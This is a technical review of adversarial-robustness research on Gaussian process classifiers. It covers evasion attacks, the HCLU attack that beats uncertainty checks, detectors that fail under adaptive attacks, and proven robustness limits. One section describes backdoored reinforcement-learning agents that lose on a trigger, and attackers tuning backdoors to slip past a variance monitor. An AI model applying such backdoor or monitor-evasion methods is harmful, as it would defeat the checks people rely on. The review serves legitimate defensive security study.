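The malware task uses about 440,000 PDF files, 93% of them harmless, with 1,223 yes-or-no features each. The spam task has 4,601 emails and 57 features, mostly word and character frequencies. The other two tasks use MNIST images, one to tell 3 from 8 and the other to tell 1 from 9.

Grosse and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM), which compresses each input to a few hidden coordinates, six for most tasks and 32 for spam. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples, then assigns the class from those coordinates. For comparison they trained ordinary SVMs and a neural network with two hidden layers. These are the accuracies after a fast gradient sign attack that changed each feature by only 0.001, which should be close to the accuracies on clean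 data:

| Model | 3 v 8 | 1 v 9 | Malware | Spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process classifier | 94.7% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 92.0% |
| GPLVM with SVM | 97.6% | 99.3% | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| Linear SVM | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 89.6% |
| Neural network | 98.7% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 93.4% |

The malware column is less impressive than it looks, since a program that called every file harmless would score about 93%.

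The team transferred most of the attacks between models. They ran the fast gradient sign, saliency map, and Carlini and Wagner attacks on neural networks, including one trained to imitate the GPLVM, and tested the resulting examples on the other models. They also transferred a one-step attack on a linear SVM, but its MNIST results are hard to interpret because every classifier got about half of the images wrong even when the change was 0.001 per pixel. Larger changes made little difference, so the size of the change cannot be the cause. The results below exclude those images.

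### Two attacks on the latent mean

The two white-box attacks follow the gradient of the latent mean, which is a weighted sum of kernel values, m(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), where xⱼ is the j-th training input. In regression without noise, the weights are α = K⁻¹y. A classifier gets different weights from its approximation method, but the formula has the same form. The weights do not depend on x, so only the kernel needs differentiating. For an RBF kernel, the derivative with respect to feature i is

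∂m/∂xᵢ = (1/ℓ²) Σⱼ αⱼ (xⱼᵢ − xᵢ) k(x, xⱼ)

Each training example with a positive weight pulls towards itself, and each one with a negative weight pushes away from itself. The kernel makes the contribution of distant examples negligible.

In the worked example with two training points, the slope of the mean at 0.3 is −2.12, so a step of 0.2 to the right should lower the mean by about 0.42. The mean actually drops by 0.44, and the step puts the input exactly on the boundary.

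Grosse and colleagues left the variance out because only the sign of the latent mean decides the class. With the probit formula, the gradient of the class probability is a positive number times

∇m − m ∇v / (2(1 + v))

At the boundary, the latent mean m is zero, so the variance term disappears and the two gradients point in the same direction. Further from the boundary, their directions can differ. An attacker who only wants to change the label can therefore reasonably target the latent mean, but it may not be the best target for causing a confident mistake.

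The first attack, GPFGS, is the counterpart of the fast gradient sign method, and the second, GPJM, is the counterpart of the saliency map attack. Successful GPJM attacks changed an average of 2.8 features on 3 v 8, 1.5 on 1 v 9, 2.0 on malware and 6.9 on spam.

A large GPFGS step can overshoot the other class and leave the training data altogether, where the mean returns to zero.

### Errors and alarms

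The alarm was the 95% rule, which rejects inputs with unusual latent values. To judge it, one needs both the share of inputs that the classifier got wrong and the share that the rule rejected. Grosse and colleagues give the two in separate tables. Put together for the Gaussian process classifier, they look like this, with the L2 attacks taken from the network that imitates the GPLVM:

| Task | Attack | Misclassified | Rejected |
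| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 v 8 | None | about 5% | 0.4% |
| 3 v 8 | GPFGS, ε = 0.2 | 4% | 0% |
| 3 v 8 | GPFGS, ε = 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 v 8 | GPJM | 27% | 0% |
| 3 v 8 | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 47% | 0% |
| Malware | None | about 2% | 11% |
| Malware | GPFGS, ε = 0.4 | 5% | 0% |
| Malware | GPJM | 33% | 0% |
| 1 v 9 | None | under 1% | 9% |
| 1 v 9 | GPFGS, ε = 0.1 | 3% | 9% |
| 1 v 9 | GPFGS, ε = 0.2 | 49% | 32% |
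| 1 v 9 | GPFGS, ε = 0.4 | 49% | 100% |
| 1 v 9 | GPJM | 3% | 30% |
| 1 v 9 | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 43% | 0% |
| Spam | None | about 8% | 8% |
| Spam | GPFGS, ε = 0.1 | 64% | 45% |
| Spam | GPFGS, ε = 0.2 | 65% | 100% |
| Spam | GPJM | 61% | 97% |
| Spam | Fast gradient sign from neural network, ε = 0.1 | 93% | 6% |
| Spam | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 38% | 0% |

Some low rejection rates do no harm because the attacks themselves failed. On 3 v 8, GPFGS with ε = 0.2 was not detected, but it did not change the error rate. The same is nearly true of GPFGS on malware.

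By contrast, GPJM raised the error rate on 3 v 8 from about 5% to 27%, and on malware to 33%. The rule rejected none of GPJM's examples on either task, though it rejected 11% of the clean files in the malware task.

The rule did best on spam, where it rejected 97% of the GPJM emails and every GPFGS email at ε = 0.2. But it failed on emails built on the neural network with ε = 0.1. The Gaussian process misclassified 93% of these, and the rule rejected only 6%, compared with 8% of clean emails, so at least 87% were both misclassified and accepted. On 1 v 9 the rule also worked only against large changes. With GPFGS at ε = 0.2, at least 17% of the images were misclassified and accepted.

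### How the latent mean and variance moved

One appendix table is described as the latent mean in the text but as the variance in its caption. Its values behave like a mean, shrinking towards zero when large attacks move inputs away from the data. The other table is described in the text as the latent variance, but its values on 3 v 8 and malware also fall towards zero as the attacks grow. The latent variance of an RBF model instead returns to its prior value far from the data, so this table can't be used as evidence about variance.

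If the first table does hold the average absolute latent mean, it explains much of the pattern. On clean data the average was 3.5 for both 1 v 9 and spam, 0.31 for malware and 0.000000012 for 3 v 8. By the probit formula, a mean of 0.31 gives a confidence of at most 0.62. On 3 v 8, every image must have had a confidence of almost exactly one half, so an attack could hardly lower it further. The classifier reached 95% accuracy there using only the sign of a tiny latent mean. A model behaves this way when its lengthscale is much too short, so that even ordinary test images count as far from the training data.

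It also means that the errors on 3 v 8 were not confident misclassifications. Some may not have come from the latent mean crossing zero. With GPFGS at ε = 0.4, the average fell to about 10⁻²⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic stores a probability that close to one half as exactly one half, and the program then has to assign a default class. If every image got the same label, the expected error rate would be 50%. On malware the default class would usually be right, which would explain the 5% error rate under the largest attack.

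On the spam data, GPFGS raised the average mean from 3.5 to 19.9 at ε = 0.1, but the average then fell to 16.8 at 0.2 and 1.0 at 0.4. As ε grew, the attack first pushed emails far into the other class and then beyond the data. The model misclassified 64% of the emails at ε = 0.1, probably many of them with high confidence.

The L2 attacks had the opposite effect. Those from the imitation network lowered the average latent mean from 3.5 to 0.18 on 1 v 9 and to 0.75 on spam, which is consistent with these attacks stopping just past the boundary. A latent mean of 0.18 gives a confidence of at most 0.57. The 95% rule could not detect this drop, because an interval wide enough to hold the latent means of both classes includes zero. A threshold on confidence would probably have caught many of these images on 1 v 9, but not on 3 v 8, where confidence was no higher on clean images than on attacked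 ones.

The GPLVM gives clearer evidence about variance because the predictive variances in its table behave as variances should. On spam, GPJM raised the average variance from 0.0000023 to 0.0001. On malware, GPFGS at ε = 0.4 raised it from 0.068 to 0.116. On the two digit tasks, the white-box attacks left it unchanged, at 0.0208 for 3 v 8 and 0.0083 for 1 v 9. The L2 attack from the imitation network made the GPLVM with its SVM misclassify 47% of the images of 3 and 8, but the average variance barely changed, from 0.0208 to 0.0207. On spam, the same attack lowered it from 0.0000023 to 0.0000014.

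The variance hypothesis held for some attacks on two of the four tasks and failed on the other two. It failed for the L2 attack on all three tasks where the team tried that attack.

### The conjecture about L2 attacks

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the L2 attacks were the most effective and the hardest to detect, and that the RBF kernel also uses L2 distance. They suggested that a kernel might be especially vulnerable to attacks that use the same distance measure, and that a different kernel might change this. To support this, they cited known results on linear models, in particular *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016).

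Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) set out the linear result in detail in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. When an attacker with a fixed budget changes the input to a linear classifier with weights w, the output can move by at most the budget times a measure of the size of w. That measure is the Euclidean length of w if the budget limits the L2 size of the change, the largest absolute weight if it limits the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 size), and the sum of the absolute weights if it limits the largest change to any feature. A designer who knows how the attacker's budget is measured can therefore penalise the matching property of the weights during training. In tests on spam and PDF malware, where the attacker prefers to change few features, they found that the SVM with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly.

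This does not support the conjecture. In the linear case, the penalty that matches the attack protects the classifier, and for an L2 attack that is an L2 penalty. The limit on the latent mean in the previous section is also evidence against it, since for an RBF kernel the limit depends on the Euclidean distance that the attacker moves the input. Russu and colleagues find that the choice of kernel is crucial for security, but that is a broader claim than saying a classifier is especially vulnerable to attacks measured by its kernel's own distance.

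The transfer tables also count against the conjecture. If the RBF kernel were to blame, models without one should have been fooled less often. On 3 v 8, the L2 examples from the imitation network fooled the Gaussian process 46.8% of the time and the linear SVM 47.2%. On spam the figures were 37.8% and 38.8%, and the neural network's were almost the same. The L∞ examples for 3 v 8 hardly fooled any model, including the type of network that the team had used to build them. Comparing the L2 and L∞ results therefore means comparing a strong attack with a weak one, which reveals little about which measure of size suits the kernel.

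In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that, like the latent mean, are weighted sums of kernel values. The kernels included the Gaussian (RBF) and Laplacian. One of their training methods, kernel ridge regression, produces the same function as the mean of Gaussian process regression. They used white-box L2 and L∞ attacks, and added a gradient-free attack in case the models only appeared robust because their gradients were uninformative.

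The kernel classifiers were consistently more robust than neural networks that had not been trained on attacked examples (adversarial training). The gap reached 40 percentage points on tasks with many classes and 70 on two-class tasks. Yadav and colleagues note that an earlier study found Gaussian-kernel SVMs not to be robust, and they stress proper tuning. Their results make it unlikely that RBF kernels are generally weak against L2 attacks. However, the results cover only predicted labels, because these classifiers have no variance. Both named kernels also use Euclidean distance, so nobody has yet tested the conjecture by changing only the kernel's distance.

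### Lengthscale and evasion

The near-zero means on 3 v 8 suggest that the lengthscale determines much of what an attack can do. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) tested this in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*. For each task, they trained two RBF classifiers with similar accuracy, one with a short lengthscale and one with a long one. On 3 v 8, the lengthscales were 1 and 8, with accuracies of 93.4% and 97.1%. On spam, the lengthscales were 0.3 and 5, with accuracies of 91.7% and 90.2%. The team then transferred attacks from neural networks, a linear SVM and a substitute Gaussian process.

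They expected the long lengthscale to do better, because a flatter function needs a larger change in the input before its output moves. In general it did worse. The short lengthscale kept more attacked inputs in their original class, especially against one-step attacks with ε above 0.01. The long lengthscale had the advantage against optimised attacks such as the L2 attack. (The captions of the plots give the opposite sign to the text, but the conclusions agree with the text.)

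A two-dimensional example shows why. With a long lengthscale, the classifier is confident even in regions where it has seen no data, so a single large step can overshoot the other class and still produce a confident misclassification. With a short lengthscale, the same step ends in a region where the classifier is uncertain. But the short lengthscale also makes the decision boundary irregular, and an attack that takes many small steps can find a place where the boundary passes close to the input.

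Grosse, Smith and Backes also let the classifier refuse any input whose output was exactly zero, which with an RBF kernel happens only far from the training data. This made no difference at a long lengthscale. At a short one, it helped or made no difference on most tasks. The exceptions were on the very unbalanced PDF malware data, where the default class had been right by luck. But on Drebin, a set of Android apps, refusal cut the short-lengthscale classifier's accuracy on clean data from 94% to 54.4%, because it rejected about two in five ordinary apps. This illustrates the narrow range described in the previous section, since a lengthscale short enough to make unfamiliar inputs stand out can also make ordinary ones stand out.

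Their theorem puts the trade-off in an extreme form. A classifier that answers only within a fixed, safe distance of some training example, and refuses everything else, can't be fooled, because an input inside the safe zone of another class really does belong to that class. A Gaussian process behaves like this if no input is similar to two training examples at once. But then the table of kernel values is the identity matrix, and the model can't use one example to learn about another. Once examples do influence each other, the model can give answers outside the safe zones. The shortened 2021 version of *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process* concludes that any Gaussian process that has learned is vulnerable. That goes further than the proof, because an answer outside the safe zones isn't guaranteed to be correct but may still be correct.

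The same experiments also showed information leaks unrelated to evasion. With a short lengthscale, an attacker could often work out which inputs were in the training set, partly from the variance, so a system that shows users its uncertainty may reveal some of its training data. A long lengthscale made the lengthscale itself easier to recover.

### Gaussian process alarms in robots and game-playing agents

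Later systems have used Gaussian process uncertainty to monitor machines in operation. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) estimates the state of a robot's joints from vision and compares the estimates with the recorded joint values. A Gaussian process predicts the differences expected in normal operation. Its variance, which changes during the movement, sets the width of the band in which normal differences should fall. The differences stayed inside the band before an attack and drifted out afterwards, triggering alarms after short delays at every attack level. A band of constant width was noticeably wider. This setting is easier than classification because the monitor can compare two sources of information about the same joints, whereas a classifier has no true label for a new input. The results do not cover attacks that keep the differences inside the band.

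*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses a Gaussian process's variance to detect backdoors in agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. An attacker tampers with the agent in advance so that it plays normally until a trigger appears, such as a small patch on the screen or an odd movement by an opponent, and then plays to lose. PolicyGuard fits the Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. A neural network first turns each sequence of states and actions into features, and the Gaussian process learns to predict the final reward from them. The variance should rise if the agent does something unlike its normal play.

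The network takes a whole episode as input, but an alarm has to work before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of many recorded episodes. It computes the variance at the current step for each combination and averages the middle half of the values.

Across seven games, the variance separated backdoored from normal steps with average scores of 0.856 for screen triggers and 0.859 for opponents' movements (0.5 is chance). A rival method scored 0.900 on the screen triggers, but it requires the agent's action probabilities. When Guo and Huang replaced the trained backdoor with a hard-coded rule ("if the trigger appears, play to lose"), the rival method's score dropped to 0.482, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868 and 0.878. Against a newer attack on Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of the backdoored steps and raised false alarms on 10% of the normal ones, or about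 20 in a normal 200-step episode.

The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than the results. It assumes that backdoored steps lie further than normal ones from all the Gaussian process's inducing points, the same kind of assumption that failed in the 2017 study. The proof also assumes that a point further from every inducing point must have greater variance, which is false. For example, with a lengthscale of 1 and noise-free observations at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the point (2.01, 0) is further from both observations than (1, 1) is, but its variance is 0.55, compared with 0.63 at (1, 1).

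Guo and Huang did test attackers who knew about the alarm, in two of the two-player games. The attackers added noise to the agent's normal actions until the variance matched that of normal play, then trained the agent to respond to the trigger with these noisy actions. The backdoor did not work when up to 40% of the training was poisoned. Above 40%, it began to work, but the agent won fewer ordinary games and the variance rose well above normal levels.

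This is better evidence than a test with unaware attackers, but it covers only one way of avoiding detection. The attackers failed because they could not train the backdoor into the agent without side effects. The adaptive test did not include a hard-coded backdoor, which needs no training. It is still unknown whether such a backdoor could make the agent lose a game without any action that the Gaussian process would flag.

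## Attacks that aim for high confidence and low uncertainty

A detector that works against attackers who ignore it may fail against attackers who take it into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that anyone who proposes a new defence test the finished version with an adaptive attack, one limited only by the agreed rules on what an attacker may do. If they then change the defence, they have to repeat the test.

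### Why detectors need adaptive tests

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial examples for neural networks. Six were much weaker than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for each detector, all ten failed. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

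One of the ten detectors resembles a Gaussian process variance check. It places a Gaussian bump on each training example, in the space of features that the network computes just before its output, and rejects inputs where the bumps are low. On MNIST it caught ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it could not work, because the nearest adversarial example scored as more typical than the original photograph 80% of the time. To beat it on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to their attack that drops to zero once the image scores as more typical than half the training images. The attack then succeeded, but the average L2 size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is about where people start to notice it.

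A single adaptive attack may make a detector look better than it is. Another detector, which measured how much a dropout network's predictions varied, still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced this to their loss function, whose values varied too widely for gradient descent to work well. In a second attack, they looked for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time.

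Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the same problem on a larger scale when they broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of testing can't be automated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which adaptive attacks keep breaking new defences. It also reports that seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, which mislead the attacker's search without making the model robust.

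### The HCLU optimisation problem

Grosse, Smith, Pfaff and Backes designed an adaptive attack for Gaussian process classifiers in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018). They had again found that thresholds on the latent mean and variance stop many ordinary attacks, as Grosse and colleagues reported in 2017, and they wanted to know whether this gave a false sense of security. For an input x, the attack solves this problem:

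minimise ‖δ‖₂

subject to: probability of the wrong class at x + δ > 0.95

and: v(x + δ) ≤ v(x)

The first line asks for the smallest change in Euclidean distance. The first constraint rules out attacks that stop just past the class boundary, where low confidence could give them away. (The printed formula only asks for the larger class probability to exceed 0.95, which many unchanged inputs already satisfy, so the wrong class has to be understood.)

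The second constraint requires the HCLU example's latent variance to be no higher than the original input's. If the original input passes an upper limit on variance, the HCLU example passes too, so the attacker does not need to know the limit. A rule that also rejects unusually low variances, such as the 95% rule of 2017, could still reject the example.

In the version of the two-point example with targets of +3 at 0 and −3 at 1, each constraint can increase how far the attacker must move the input. From 0.3, changing the label takes a move of 0.2, to the boundary at 0.5, while reaching 95% confidence takes a move of 0.45, to about 0.75. The variance there is 0.016, already below the original 0.021, so the variance constraint requires no further movement. At 0.1, the original variance is only 0.0036. An attacker starting there reaches 95% confidence after a move of 0.65 but must continue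 to 0.9, a move of 0.8, before the variance is low enough.

A standard optimiser can handle this problem because the Gaussian process is smooth. With an RBF kernel, both the mean and the variance have exact derivatives everywhere. The derivative of the mean appeared in the previous section. For the variance, write β(x) = (K + τ²I)⁻¹c(x). The derivative with respect to feature i is then

∂v/∂xᵢ = −(2/ℓ²) Σⱼ βⱼ(x) (xⱼᵢ − xᵢ) k(x, xⱼ)

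For a classifier, the noise term again comes from the approximation method. One common type of solver replaces each constraint with a linear approximation at the current input, finds the smallest change that satisfies these approximations, applies it and repeats. Grosse's team used SciPy, a general-purpose scientific library for Python.

Bayesian neural networks are harder to attack this way because their uncertainty measures are far from smooth. Grosse's team therefore also attacked the Gaussian process as a stand-in, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on a Bayesian network.

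### Success rates and the size of the changes

The first version of the paper covers four of the tasks from 2017, with newly trained classifiers:

| Task | Accuracy on clean data | HCLU success | Average size of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 v 9 | 99.6% | 100% | 47.4 |
| 3 v 8 | 96.7% | 93% | 23.4 |
| Malware | 99.4% | 100% | 39.5 |
| Spam | 92.7% | 100% | 0.64 |

A revised version has five two-class tasks and 750 samples, and reports 100% success. The confidence often stopped near 0.948, just short of the target. The shortfall makes little practical difference, since at zero variance it corresponds to a latent mean of 1.63 instead of 1.64. Solvers usually stop at a constraint, within some numerical tolerance, because extra confidence would require a larger change.

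The success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the problem sets no limit on the size of δ. An attacker could replace the image with a training image of the other class. The classifier would usually be confident about that image, and its variance there would be low, so a solution nearly always exists. The significance of the result therefore depends on how large the changes were.

The figures for the digits are puzzling. Grosse's team describe them as L2 sizes, but if every pixel lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible L2 distance between two MNIST images is 28, so an average of 47.4 is impossible. The figures may be squared distances, in which case the changes were 6.9 for 1 v 9 and 4.8 for 3 v 8, and the malware figure would correspond to flipping about 40 yes-or-no features. Alternatively, the pixels may have had a different scale, or they may have gone outside the normal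 range, which the problem as written does not forbid.

If the distances are squared, the changes to the digits were larger than the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice. Grosse's team say that the altered digits still look like the originals and not like the other class. The changes could still be visible, since a person can easily read a 9 with grey smudges around it. An HCLU example can therefore be a real failure of the classifier even if a person can easily see that the image was altered.

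### The cost of keeping the variance low

Grosse's team also ran the attack without the second constraint. The resulting examples often had higher variance than the originals, so the constraint mattered. But on every task except 3 v 8, adding it changed the average size of δ by no more than 1, and the attack changed about the same number of features either way. On 3 v 8, the examples made with and without the constraint differed in strength.

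For spam, a difference of up to 1 is uninformative because the whole change averaged only 0.64. For 1 v 9 and malware, it means the variance constraint added at most 2% or 3% to the attacker's change, so checking the variance gave almost no protection beyond requiring 95% confidence. The confidence requirement itself may have increased the attacker's change much more, as it did in the two-point example.

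Let θ be the angle between the direction that raises confidence in the wrong class fastest and the direction that raises the variance fastest, and suppose that moving in the first direction also raises the variance. For small changes to the input, holding the variance constant multiplies the size of the change needed for the same gain in confidence by 1/sin θ. The change must be 100% larger at 30 degrees, 41% larger at 45 degrees and 15% larger at 60 degrees, but no larger at 90 degrees. An increase of 3% or less implies an angle of at least 76 degrees. This is only a rough guide, because the changes in the attacks were not small.

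The attacker could remove the rise in variance without also losing confidence, so confidence and variance did not depend on the input in the same way. The revised paper reports "subtle differences" between the features that influence the two, for most tasks. The angle alone does not identify those features, because two directions can be at right angles while using the same pixels. For instance, one might brighten two pixels while the other brightens the first and darkens the second. In a space of 784 dimensions, two random directions are typically about 88 degrees apart, so high dimension may explain most of why the attacker could meet the constraint with little loss of confidence.

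### Transfer to other models

HCLU examples also fooled models that the attack had not used. In the paper's first version, an ordinary neural network and a linear SVM classified about 1% of them correctly on 1 v 9 and malware, and a Bayesian neural network classified 5% correctly. On 3 v 8, most models classified about 20% correctly, and the linear SVM did worse. On spam, the two networks classified about 10% correctly and the linear SVM about half. The revised version adds a second Gaussian process classifier to the transfer tests.

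An SVM with an RBF kernel seems to have held up better on spam and malware. Grosse's team reported that its accuracy was no better than random guessing, which they list as 70% for spam and 96% for malware, where nearly all the files are harmless. If they meant those figures, the SVM still classified most inputs correctly, perhaps because it gave nearly every input the more common label.

With two classes and balanced data, random errors would leave a model right about half the time. An accuracy of 1% means that the changes consistently pushed inputs into the other class. Such different models would be unlikely to agree so well if the attack had only exploited a quirk of one Gaussian process. More likely, the changes added features that all the models associate with the other class. This makes the attack more practical, because an attacker can build it without access to the target. But the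 agreement between models is also consistent with the changes being fairly large.

The Bayesian network's confidence and uncertainty did not reliably indicate its errors. When it misclassified an HCLU example, it often did so with high confidence and low uncertainty, and it classified some examples correctly with low confidence. Discarding the doubtful cases would have removed some correct answers and kept many wrong ones.

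For comparison, Grosse's team used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make examples on ordinary networks, then tested them on the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network. The attack has a setting for how far the wrong class's score must exceed the next highest. Raising it makes the original network more confident in its mistake, but it did not consistently raise the Gaussian process's confidence. Neither the Gaussian process nor the Bayesian network made highly confident mistakes on these examples. At least on these tasks, attacking a Gaussian process was a better way to produce confident mistakes in a Bayesian network than attacking an ordinary network. A defender who tested the Bayesian network only with examples from ordinary networks would have underestimated its vulnerability.

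### Whether uncertainty can still serve as a defence

Grosse's team conclude that thresholds on Bayesian confidence and uncertainty work against conventional attacks, or when the attacker does not know about them, and that this amounts to security by obscurity. In a 2022 talk, *On the Limitations of Bayesian Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse again said that these measures are easy to fool once the attack takes them into account.

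The experiments clearly show that a confident mistake can come with low variance, but they are weaker evidence that a variance check is useless. All the tasks have two classes and are small by modern standards, and 750 samples are few for a model whose variance depends on how densely the training data cover the input space. The changes were also large on one task built from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and a variance check that forces attackers to make obvious changes would still have some value.

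Testing on small tasks is probably the least serious of these limitations. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors tended to do better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, so a check that fails on MNIST is unlikely to work on harder images.

The lack of tests with other kernels and lengthscales is more serious. Grosse and colleagues varied the lengthscale in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, but only against transferred attacks that ignored the variance. Nobody has reported how the size of an HCLU change depends on the lengthscale, or whether some lengthscale makes the second constraint hard to meet without also causing many ordinary inputs to be rejected.

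An average change of 4.8 could mean that nearly every image needs a change of about that size, or that some need very little. The reported variance in size was below 1 on all tasks, which suggests that nearly every digit image needs a change close to the average. Attack success rates at sizes of 1, 2 and 3 would show whether this is right, and a defender could compare them with the rates for an attack that only changes the label.

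### The public implementation and later work

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, includes the HCLU attack for classifiers built with the Gaussian process package GPy. By default, the attack requires 95% confidence and keeps every feature between 0 and 1, but it allows the variance to rise to 100 times its original value. In the two-point example, the variance limit for an input at 0.3 would be 2.1, which has no effect because the model's variance can never exceed 1. Reproducing the attack from the paper requires setting the multiplier to 1.0, and a test with the default setting may not show how the model handles low-uncertainty attacks.

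The toolbox's notebook *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy* runs the attack on 100 two-dimensional training points arranged in two interlocking crescents. In the first run, with a 75% confidence target and the default variance limit, the attack moves some inputs away from all the data instead of towards the other class. This lowers the probability of the correct class towards one half, so a solver that follows local gradients can follow that path. But the gradient vanishes far from the data, and the solver never gets close to a confident misclassification.

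The second run limits the variance to 90% of its original value, which keeps the examples closer to the training data. The low-uncertainty constraint can therefore help the attacker by keeping the search away from regions where it can get stuck. Projected gradient descent has no such constraint, and many of its attempts in the notebook fail. A defender who tried only that attack could conclude that the model is robust when the attack had failed because of a misleading gradient. Starting the search from several places, including training examples of the other class, would be a sensible way to strengthen HCLU.

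As of 2026, there seems to be no published replication of HCLU on larger tasks and no clearly stronger attack on the latent variance of a Gaussian process classifier. Later researchers have mostly studied neural networks, and some seem to have overlooked the 2018 work. For example, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with the first attack on an uncertainty measure. New detectors based on uncertainty continue to appear, including *USAD* in 2026.

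*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* presents the most general attack so far. The attacker chooses a whole target distribution for the prediction, then changes the input to bring the model's predictive distribution as close to it as possible. The attack requires only samples from the model's predictions, not exact formulas, and the experiments cover a range of L2 budgets. For Gaussian process regression, an attacker could use it to set both the predicted value and the error bars.

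It does not fully replace HCLU for classification. With two classes, the predictive distribution over labels is a single probability, and many combinations of latent mean and variance give the same value. An attack that controls only this probability does not determine which combination results, so an attacker facing a separate check on latent variance would still need something like HCLU's second constraint.

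A stronger attack could show that smaller changes are enough, but a failed search cannot prove that an input is safe. Proving that requires a method that covers every input in a region. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) presents one that computes the lowest and highest class probabilities in the region to any chosen accuracy.

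## Proven limits on how far an attack can move the prediction

A proof of robustness covers every input in a stated set, so it holds for any attack that stays within that set, regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge. This includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. If an attack in testing moves the prediction almost as far as the proven limit, the two results together show how vulnerable the model is.

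Gaussian processes suit this kind of proof because the latent mean and variance have explicit formulas. The general limits described earlier on how far each can move are already proven, but the limit on the mean can be far too pessimistic because it uses the same worst-case slope across the whole input space. Tighter limits have to account for where the training points lie.

### Confident mistakes anywhere in the input space

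Smith and colleagues ask how many input features an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. They count features because real attackers often control only part of the input, such as the area of a road sign covered by a sticker. They focus on confident mistakes because a self-driving car that is only 55% sure a traffic light is green should stop anyway.

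Most guarantees apply to the neighbourhood of one input, so a defender has to compute a new guarantee for each input. Smith and colleagues' guarantee applies to the whole input space, including inputs the model has not yet received.

The guarantee depends on what counts as confident. With a logistic function, going from 5% to 95% takes a change of 5.9 in the latent function. (The paper gives 2.94, which is the distance from 50% to 95%.) A designer could make such a change impossible by shrinking the latent function until no prediction reaches 95%, but this would not make the classifier any better. Smith and colleagues therefore use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the latent mean at the training points as the confidence thresholds, which move closer together if the latent function shrinks.

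#### The slicing algorithm

With an RBF kernel, each training point's bump in the latent mean is a product of one factor for each feature, so changing a single feature changes only one factor. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Choose a feature and cut its range into slices.
2. Choose the slice where the change starts and the slice where it ends. For each training point, find the largest increase in its contribution that such a change could cause.
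3. Use these increases as the weights of a new sum of bumps over the remaining features, and calculate an upper limit on that sum.
4. Repeat for every pair of slices and keep the largest result. This is the most that changing the feature can raise the latent mean, wherever the input starts.
5. Do the same for every feature. Then add the limits together, largest first, until the total reaches the distance between the thresholds.

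If the three largest limits add up to less than that distance, an attacker must change at least four features. The limits can be added because the attacker's changes can be treated one at a time, and each limit holds from any starting point.

The result is pessimistic because step 2 finds the worst case for each training point separately, even when no single input could produce all of them at once. Slicing reduces the problem. In the earlier example, with training points at 0 and 1, targets of +1 and −1, and inputs between 0 and 2, the true maximum rise in the mean is 2.42, from its minimum near 1.55 to its maximum at 0. Without slices, the limit is 3.20, because the calculation uses a starting input of 2 for the training point at 0 and a starting input of 1 for the training point at 1. Four slices lower the limit to 2.90, and eight lower it to 2.69.

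Step 3 is hardest when there are many features. Smith and colleagues evaluate the sum on a grid and add an allowance for a peak between grid points. A grid over hundreds of features would be too large, so they first project the training points onto a few principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Projection can only bring points closer together, which can only raise a sum of positive bumps, so the limit stays valid. To handle negative bumps, they combine each one with a nearby positive bump and prove that a single positive bump at the pair's peak is never lower than the pair.

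#### How many pixels an attacker must change

On MNIST images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, with 100 training examples of the digits 3 and 5, a Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 2 was over 80% accurate. An attacker would have to change at least three pixels to cause a confident misclassification. Logistic regression was only about 70% accurate, and its guaranteed minimum was two pixels.

The largest guarantees came from full-size images of the digits 0 and 1. The classifier used 475 of the 784 pixels and was trained on 1,000 examples, which a sparse approximation condensed into four inducing points. The last column below is calculated from the distance between the thresholds, assuming they are equally far from zero. The calculation ignores the variance, and including it would lower the figures.

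| Lengthscale | Accuracy | Pixels the attacker must change | Distance between thresholds | Implied confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | 90.5% | at least 15 | 12.5 | 99.8% |
| 10.0 | 100% | at least 76 | 4.9 | 92% |
| 21.5 | 100% | at least 44 | 3.5 | 85% |
| 46.4 | 99% | at least 58 | 2.5 | 78% |

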